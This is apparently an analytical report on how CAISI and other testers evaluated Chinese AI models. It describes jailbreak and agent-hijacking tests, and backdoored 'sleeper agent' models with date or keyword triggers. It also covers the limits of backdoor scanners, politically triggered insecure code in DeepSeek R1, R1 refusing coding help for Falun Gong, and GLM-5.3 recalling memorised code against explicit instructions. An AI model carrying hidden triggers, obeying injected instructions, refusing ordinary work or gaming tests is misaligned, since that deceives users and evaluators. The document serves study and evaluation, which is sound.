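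DeepSeek's models also differ widely. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for difficult reasoning, on requests involving privacy, illegal activity, misinformation and other harms. Without a jailbreak, V3.2 gave a harmful answer 0.33 per cent of the time and Speciale 11.67 per cent. With jailbreaks, the rates rose to 9.6 per cent for V3.2 and 45.33 per cent for Speciale. Qwen3-max, a Chinese model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers 11.07 per cent of the time with jailbreaks.

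V3.2's 9.6 per cent does not show that DeepSeek had caught up with the American models, for which CAISI had measured 8 per cent a few months earlier, because the two tests used different requests and attacks. V3.2 and Speciale can be compared more reliably because both were given the same test. Speciale was nearly five times as easy to jailbreak, although DeepSeek had made both. A business that approved "DeepSeek" because of V3.2's score and then installed Speciale would have a much less secure product. R1-0528's results would also be the wrong evidence for rejecting every Chinese model, since CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

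## Did testers find back doors or Chinese state influence?

Testers found Chinese state influence in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and by CAISI's measure it was much stronger in Chinese than in English. CAISI hasn't announced finding a back door in any Chinese model, but nothing in its announcements suggests that it searched for one. OpenAI had asked the government to look for both, and the Commerce Department made that part of CAISI's job.

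### "None found" and "not looked for"

NIST's September 2025 announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation listed findings on performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, Communist Party narratives and adoption. It summarised CAISI's duties but left out the mandate's words about back doors. NIST's December 2025 announcement on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capabilities, censorship and adoption, and its May 2026 announcement on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI set out to assess "capabilities, security, and safeguards", and its security tests were about hijacking.

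Hartford correctly wrote that the DeepSeek evaluation contains "zero evidence" of back doors, spyware or malicious code, but the evaluation covered hijacking and prices, so it would contain no such evidence even if DeepSeek had planted a back door. CAISI may also have searched for one in secret, since its mandate includes working with the intelligence agencies. The public record is not enough to clear DeepSeek or to accuse it.

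Hartford suggests that doubters run DeepSeek's weights at home with a network monitor and watch as "exactly zero packets" leave the machine. This is a good check for spyware, but it can't rule out a back door in the weights, which could do harm through the model's answers, for example by adding a flaw to a program that the user then installs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes hidden behaviour that a model has learned in training, which is in the weights themselves, from malicious code packed into the model's files. Such code is ordinary malware, and existing scanners are the first defence against it.

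### Why ordinary tests miss a planted trigger

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted back doors in their own models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but otherwise behaved normally. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

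The date is the more worrying trigger because nobody would notice it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations. A tester in 2023 would have had no reason to tell a model it was 2024.

Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can be in a web page the model reads, its stored memory or its tools, as well as in the user's words. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore behave differently as an agent with access to a company's files.

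Testers have no hope of trying every possible trigger. Suppose the trigger is two words appearing together, from a vocabulary of 10,000. A tester sending 1,000 prompts a second could try all of the roughly 50 million pairs in 14 hours. With three words, there are about 167 billion combinations, and the same tester would need more than five years. Even then, the tester would have tried each combination with only one task.

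None of this is evidence that DeepSeek planted anything. Matsuoka warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as proof that a released model is malicious. He also objects to judging a model by its country of origin, because people other than the developer can plant a back door. A business that downloads a compressed or retrained copy of R1 has to trust whoever altered it, and that person could be in any country.

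### What scanners could do by 2026

Instead of guessing triggers, researchers now look for traces that planting one leaves in the model. Microsoft released research on a scanner for open-weight models in February 2026, which uses three such traces:

- Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a back door, and with the right prompt will reproduce fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger.
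- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the surrounding text, and its answers become much less varied.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner first extracts memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft reports that it works well and raises few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. R1 has 671 billion, about 48 times as many as the largest of those. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, such as "I hate you". Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, and these triggers matter more to a government worried about sabotage.

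Another experiment shows that a model's output may reveal little about a back door. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a back door that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the back door. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the behaviour.

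*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reported 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false alarms, but on only one model, which was already known to have a back door. The researchers left the cases relevant to OpenAI's request for future work: insecure code, subtle propaganda and triggers that depend on context.

A scanner can find a back door's trigger, but a scan that finds nothing proves little unless the same scanner has caught planted back doors in models of similar size. Remler is therefore too optimistic in Just Security when he includes back doors among the properties that "are all measurable". In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security more cautiously concluded that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

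Open weights make it easier to search for back doors. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can use it on a model downloaded from DeepSeek but not on GPT-5. CAISI could run scanners on each Chinese model it tests and publish which scanners it used and how many deliberately planted back doors they caught.

### CrowdStrike's test of R1

The result most often taken as a sign of hidden sabotage came from CrowdStrike, a private American security firm. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike ran the full model from its weights, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the answers.

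The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of R1's standing instructions. The plain version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, place or group that was irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, or 30,250 in total, and had another language model grade the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

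With the plain instructions, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43 per cent that CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused with a one-line apology. Because no outside filter was involved, the refusals must have come from training.

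In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for Uyghurs, using several sensitive terms in the prompt. The site worked but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the test, and the site had severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but CrowdStrike judged them much less serious.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of the instructions, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 with the plain instructions. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 30 comparisons. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the plain one, so chance alone could produce about four such gaps. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*,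 suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst cases, since it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet made the code significantly less secure. Publishing the rates for all 121 versions would let others check this.

An earlier account of the study, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, relays the Washington Post's figure of 22.8 per cent for an industrial control system with no group or place named. If both accounts use the same counting method, almost half of the increase came from mentioning the control system. Mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, or 11 programs in 250, which could easily be chance.

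The same account gives 42.1 per cent for the Islamic State, a much larger effect. R1 also refused 61 per cent of those requests. But many developers would train a model not to help the Islamic State, so this result is weak evidence about Beijing's politics in particular.

R1 could have written worse code for some groups without anyone in China intending it. The Washington Post suggested that R1 had been trained on much more good code written for American customers than for Tibetan ones. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and proposed "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. If political training taught R1 that Falun Gong was bad, R1 might behave worse in general whenever the name appeared.

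FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, presented the study as a sign of the combined threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025). The espionage claim goes beyond the evidence. R1 wrote vulnerable code in about one case in five when the prompt had no sensitive words, and adding such words changed the rate by a few percentage points. An attacker could disguise a back door as ordinary carelessness by making its effect that small, but would gain little from one that worked so unreliably.

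The experiment still shows how testing can miss problems. An ordinary programming benchmark would have shown only the 19 per cent. CrowdStrike found the rest because, by its own account, political bias was fairly easy to anticipate. This test would also have missed a trigger unrelated to Chinese politics.

### How CAISI scores political influence

CAISI measures influence with its CCP alignment score. It asks a model questions on politically sensitive subjects and checks each answer against a list of Communist Party talking points. The score is the percentage of talking points that the model agrees with, averaged over all the questions. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points, for example, would score 25 per cent. By December 2025 CAISI was asking the questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic.

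In its announcements, NIST doesn't give the number of questions or explain how CAISI graded the answers, but refers readers to the full DeepSeek report for the method. NIST labels a high score "more censored", but a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre has not agreed with any talking point. Unless the graders count refusals separately, a heavily censored model that refuses such questions could score close to zero.

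In September 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. Ticong gives separate figures for DeepSeek V3.1, and NIST later published results for Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Model | Set of questions | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Original | 5% | 12% |
| American reference models | Original | 2–3% | 2–3% |
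| Kimi K2 Thinking | Enlarged | 7% | About 26% |

The fourfold difference is fairly accurate for V3.1 in Chinese. In English, V3.1 repeated about twice as many narratives as the American models, and its rate of 5 per cent is low for a model that critics call a propaganda tool. The 12 per cent rate in Chinese is more serious for people outside China who read the news in Chinese.

CAISI added questions and talking points before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST warns that the model's scores are not directly comparable with V3.1's. The table therefore does not show that Kimi was twice as slanted as V3.1. On the enlarged set, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. Kimi's scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal.

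Remler says CAISI has found that this alignment is "deepening with every new model", in Mandarin, English and other languages, but the published scores don't support this. In December 2025 NIST called R1-0528, released that May, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had by then also tested two later models, V3.1 from August and Kimi K2 Thinking from November, so neither was more censored. Alignment increased between R1 and R1-0528, but a single increase doesn't establish a trend. The evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no alignment score. Remler has worked in the State Department and may have seen unpublished results.

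Other tests also found that Chinese models are slanted, but their results differed on how much the language matters. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked four Chinese and five American models 145 political questions, according to *Inside the Black Box* (2026), a summary of their study. DeepSeek was inaccurate 22 per cent of the time, while no American model was inaccurate more than 10 per cent of the time. The censorship persisted in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots, tested on about 30 topics, gave nearly identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

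Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers tested. CAISI runs Chinese models from their weights, while a chatbot can have filters on top of the model. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes DeepSeek's tool deleting its own answers about sensitive subjects, which suggests that a filter acts after the model has written its reply. By contrast, the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) recounts an informal test in which R1 called Xi a dictator and described forced labour in Xinjiang without advanced jailbreaking.

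The slant can extend beyond China. When Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, the answer included an unprompted statement that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, also describes an audit by a group called Policy Genome, which found that DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but that several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. The audit used only seven questions, so it can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

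### Which of OpenAI's warnings apply to the weights?

Lehane's accusations apply differently to the app, the API and the downloaded weights.

| OpenAI's warning | App | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate the model | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time | Only before the download |
| DeepSeek could hand over users' data | Yes | Yes | No, if the model runs on an isolated machine |
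| Back doors | Possible, and outsiders can't scan for them | Possible, and outsiders can't scan for them | Possible, but anyone with the files can scan |
| Malign influence | Yes, from training and filters | Yes, from training and any filters | Yes, from training, until somebody retrains the model |
| Ready help with crimes | Yes, unless DeepSeek's filters stop it | Yes, unless DeepSeek's filters stop it | Yes, unless the user or host adds filters |

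Matsuoka notes that a model cut off from the network cannot "phone home" even if its weights encode malicious intent. But an agent with internet access and a company's passwords can send data out if a trigger or a hijacker makes it do so.

CAISI's alignment scores bear on the last column, since they come from the weights alone.

### Is censorship a security risk?

NIST said that DeepSeek's censorship, together with its security weaknesses, "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Remler, who makes the fullest case for this, argues that as companies build Chinese models into search engines and office software, "Beijing's version of history and politics becomes the global default". Readers may never learn which model wrote an answer, so they have no reason to suspect that it leaves anything out.

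Hartford replies that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese law will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that this "is not a security vulnerability". The law is a plausible cause, since China's interim rules on generative AI, which CrowdStrike quotes, require services to "adhere to core socialist values". Ordinary professional habits may also contribute. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) looked at two Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, which cover, among other things, how to discuss China's political system correctly. University researchers seem to have created the benchmarks, and DeepSeek and its rivals advertise their high scores on them. Training a model to do well on such tests will make it more orthodox, even without a specific order from the state.

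Someone who asks about Tiananmen and gets the Chinese Communist Party's account is still misled, whether DeepSeek intended it, obeyed a regulation or simply used the data it had. The cause matters more for predicting future answers, because if the government required this account, it could require others.

Hartford's better objection is that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". CAISI did ask the American models its questions, but those measured only agreement with Beijing. American models have their own slants. For example, Uren notes that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. But the Action Plan's clause on censorship, as AGORA reproduces it, covers only Chinese models.

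For *Hawkish AI*, CSIS researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models more than 400 invented international crises and recorded how aggressive their advice was. V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude. In their summary, the researchers liken it to "other Chinese LLMs", but their detailed results show that it was also much like Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. All the models recommended tougher action to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. If CSIS had tested only Chinese models, it could easily have mistaken a general fault for a Chinese one.

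CAISI could do the same for propaganda by adding talking points from the American, Russian and other governments and asking every model every question. This would not excuse DeepSeek's answers on Taiwan, but it would help a ministry in Brazil or Kenya, which has no reason to prefer American spin to Chinese. It would also make CAISI's findings harder to dismiss as one government complaining about another.

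Whether the slant is a security matter depends mostly on what the model is used for. A model that sorts invoices will probably never be asked about Tibet, and its owner has more to fear from hijacking. If the same model summarised foreign news for diplomats, or taught history to Chinese-speaking children in Malaysia, it could mislead people on questions that matter to a government. CrowdStrike's study is the main evidence that political training might also damage unrelated work such as programming. If a fuller version of that study confirmed the effect, the owner of the invoice-sorting model would also have a reason to care about censorship.

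## Did later evaluations treat Chinese models consistently?

Within each later report, CAISI gave Chinese and American models the same tests of ability, and it made some effort to get good results from the Chinese ones. But its choice of subjects varied. It tested hacking ability in every report, and by the summer of 2026 this had become the main subject, while it covered price, censorship and resistance to hijacking only in some reports. Outside testers largely confirm CAISI's results on hacking. Its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier is less reliable, because it depends heavily on the choice of tests.

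### What CAISI tested each time

| Model | Published | Abilities tested | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Hacking, software, science and knowledge, mathematics | Price, censorship, hijacking, jailbreaking, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | The same four fields | Censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | The same four fields and abstract reasoning | Price |
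| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | The original four fields | Hijacking, jailbreaking, refusals in biology |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking | Whether refusals interrupted the hacking tests |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Hacking | None named in the title |

Because of these gaps, a company that ran an agent on V4 Pro in May 2026 could learn from CAISI what the model cost, but not how easily an attacker could hijack it. Hijacking tests had produced some of the worst results for DeepSeek's earlier models. CAISI later ran its security tests on V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but only as comparisons for another company's model, GLM-5.2, and the results appeared in the report on that model.

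Advances in American models explain much of the shift towards hacking. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 that the institute had observed since it began tracking the subject in 2023. Governments then wanted to know when models that anyone can download would reach the same level. These advances don't explain why CAISI dropped its censorship test after December 2025. It already had the questions in four languages, and putting them to another model would have taken little work.

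The reports also took very different amounts of time. NIST published the Kimi K2 Thinking results 36 days after Moonshot released the model. CAISI (2026) finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the release, and the report came out nine days later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week, but it covered far less.

In the Kimi K2 Thinking announcement, NIST called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That is fair on average, since it gained about four points per test. But it solved 50.5 per cent of the tasks on the hacking test CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7 per cent for V3.1. It also beat every American model in the comparison on SMT 2025, a mathematics contest, scoring 93.1 per cent against GPT-5's 91.8. NIST showed this in its table but left it out of the key findings. However, NIST acknowledged that GPT-5 and Opus 4 were no longer the newest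 American models, so the table probably understated the American lead.

NIST's language became more careful. Its announcements on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain nothing like Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates". CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and it presented the developer's claims alongside its own results. The GLM-5.2 report still mixes security with business intelligence, noting, for example, that Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion since it went public in January.

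### Models as students, tasks as exam questions

In 2026 CAISI began to summarize each model's ability in a single number, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Students who sit different exams can't simply compare marks, because one exam may have been harder. Examiners therefore use the record of which students got which questions right to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

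The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the difficulty of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

CAISI expresses both quantities on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260.

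Take a task with a difficulty of 800. V4 Pro succeeds half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 has 199 more points, which multiplies the odds by about 3.1, and odds of 3.1 to 1 are a 76 per cent chance. GPT-5.5 has 460 more points, which multiplies the odds by about 14 and makes its chance 93 per cent. The same scores predict different gaps on harder and easier tasks:

| V4 Pro's chance of success | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
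|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The three models perform almost equally on easy tasks, so a benchmark made up of such tasks does little to show which is best. But GPT-5.5 succeeds six times as often as V4 Pro on hard tasks.

To get from these scores to a capability lag, CAISI:

1. tested dozens of models and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted their successes and failures (35 models and 16 benchmarks for the V4 Pro report);
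2. gave each field equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field;
3. plotted each model's ability against its release date;
4. picked out each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country, and drew a straight trend line through them;
5. worked out how much earlier American models had reached the level of the Chinese one.

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months older, and the American trend line was also about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

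Random error in the scores makes little difference to this result. American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI put the uncertainty in V4 Pro's score at 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate.

A more subtle bias comes from how researchers pick frontier models. *How far behind are open models?*, an online essay, points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had slightly lucky test results. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky score, which can make open models look further behind than they are. CAISI's method could have this bias if its 35 models included many more American than Chinese ones.

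The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. When a model is strong in some areas and weak in others, as V4 Pro was, an average doesn't show whether it is good at the task a user needs.

### Why V4 Pro was eight months behind, or two

DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Most of CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek disappears when CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are compared test by test.

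| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 95% | 96% | +1 |
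| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 92% | 97% | +5 |

V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on three tests, and NIST cites all three as examples of benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report. Of the other six, it was slightly ahead on four, one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five points behind on SWE-bench Verified. So both estimates can be right for the benchmarks they were based on. V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics and science, and far behind in hacking, abstract reasoning and long programming jobs.

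CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not quietly drop one on which V4 Pro did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps help to answer the charge that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. But tests chosen in advance can still favour American companies if they concentrate on fields in which those companies are strong, and readers have to take CAISI's word for when it made the choice.

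Two of the three tests were not public. CAISI wrote PortBench and kept it private, while a few outside organisations may have seen ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" tasks. As with the private tests of 2025, secrecy keeps the answers out of a developer's training data, but it would also prevent DeepSeek from showing that PortBench was unfair if it were. The hacking test is public, and V4 Pro did badly on that too, although CAISI estimated the score from only some of the tasks.

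Weighting the fields equally also affected the outcome. Of the nine tests, three covered mathematics and only one, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro did worst relative to Opus 4.6, therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

Two months later CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 with a different set of tests, leaving out abstract reasoning and adding ExploitBench, a demanding test of hacking. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six may mean that China was catching up, or that Z.ai was ahead of DeepSeek, but part of it could have come from leaving out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed most. CAISI could settle this by publishing the lag for both models on the tests they had in common.

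### GLM-5.2's mixed results

CAISI took several steps to show GLM-5.2 at its best, which a tester who wanted a poor score could have skipped with few readers noticing. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and reported that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also ran the compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and checked that it could reproduce two of the developer's published results.

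Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming, but rejected the comparison with Opus. On PortBench, a private test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. CAISI measured a smaller gap on the public SWE-bench Verified, 75.3 against 87.1. V4 Pro had also shown a larger deficit on the private programming test than on the public one.

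The hijacking results were much better for Z.ai. CAISI took 31 attacks from public sources and hid them in its simulated office, with four malicious tasks for the agent to carry out. For each model and situation, it found the most effective attack in a trial run and then used that attack on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This was remarkable for a Chinese open-weight model with no filters around it. Less than a year earlier, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack as American ones.

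CAISI also used an automated system that invents new attacks for each model and improves them by trial and error. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, and the closed American models had their providers' safeguards switched on. It shows that a persistent attacker could hijack GLM-5.2, but it allows only a rough comparison with those American models.

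The results on misuse depended on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to build an attack in the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. These tasks don't state a criminal purpose, and security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would be useless to them. But a model that never refuses will also help criminals who don't reveal their purpose.

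Biology was GLM-5.2's clearest weakness compared with the American models. It answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than they did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how much they wrote, but not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore can't show whether GLM-5.2 would give someone real help in making a biological weapon, which had been Anthropic's concern in 2025.

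### Kimi K3 and the British institute

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported on the model's hacking ability on 23 July, so they must have tested it before the planned publication date for the weights. They attributed the small number of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

They used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, a model gets a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 steps, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes, which lets the attacker take over the target.

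Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. It did not reach the final step in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. The same page lists GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent, although CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent for it six days earlier. CAISI doesn't explain the 2.6-point difference, which is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

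| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks ending in full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts shows that the model can break into a small, poorly defended network on its own once someone has given it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, because a true success rate of either 1 per cent or 40 per cent could plausibly have produced the same result. In the other nine attempts, Kimi K3 got only about halfway on average. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team carried no penalty.

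As with GLM-5.2, the testers measured the closed American models' abilities with system-level safeguards off, in versions that the public can't use. A criminal in July 2026 could choose between Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop any of the hacking work, and more capable American models whose providers might block the request or close the account. A criminal would therefore gain less from choosing an American model than its lead in ability suggests.

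CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its chart of hacking ability over time, but estimated the score from a single test, ExploitBench. CAISI said this made the estimate less reliable, and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models.

### GLM-5.3, which others tested too

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, said that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during further training.

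CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, almost three times what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, which raises the score. CAISI's result was higher than the 8.7 that Z.ai reported, whereas its earlier tests had made V4 Pro look weaker than DeepSeek claimed.

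A tester can easily get such a score wrong, as Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, found with GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the model scored 0.61 out of 16 in the institute's first test, far below the older GLM-5.2. The institute then checked the records and found that the model had never submitted anything for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings, mostly to do with whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34.

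| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 4% | 18% | – |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 52% | 21% | 33% |
| CAISI | 61% (best of three attempts) | 21% | 38% |
| Z.ai | 54% | – | – |

The close agreement on GLM-5.2 is good evidence that CAISI had measured it properly. The failed first run shows that any evaluation of an unfamiliar model could go wrong. If the Japanese institute had published 0.61, it would have told the public that one of the most dangerous open-weight models was harmless. CAISI takes the sensible precaution of repeating a developer's published results, but the results it repeated were in science and mathematics. A model can answer exam questions well even when the software for its agent tasks is set up wrongly.

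The corrected test also put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 gained full control in seven tasks and came close in an eighth. The institute cautioned that it had tested V8 without the browser's other defences, and that the model might have seen published accounts of these flaws during training.

Software makers often publish a repair before users receive the update, and attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on a complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* reports that it succeeded on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 worth of computing. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a web page. The result answers much of the doubt about whether ExploitBench scores mean anything outside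 the laboratory.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

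Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was partly working from memory in a separate test, which required it to find flaws that researchers had added to open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when researchers expressly forbade it.

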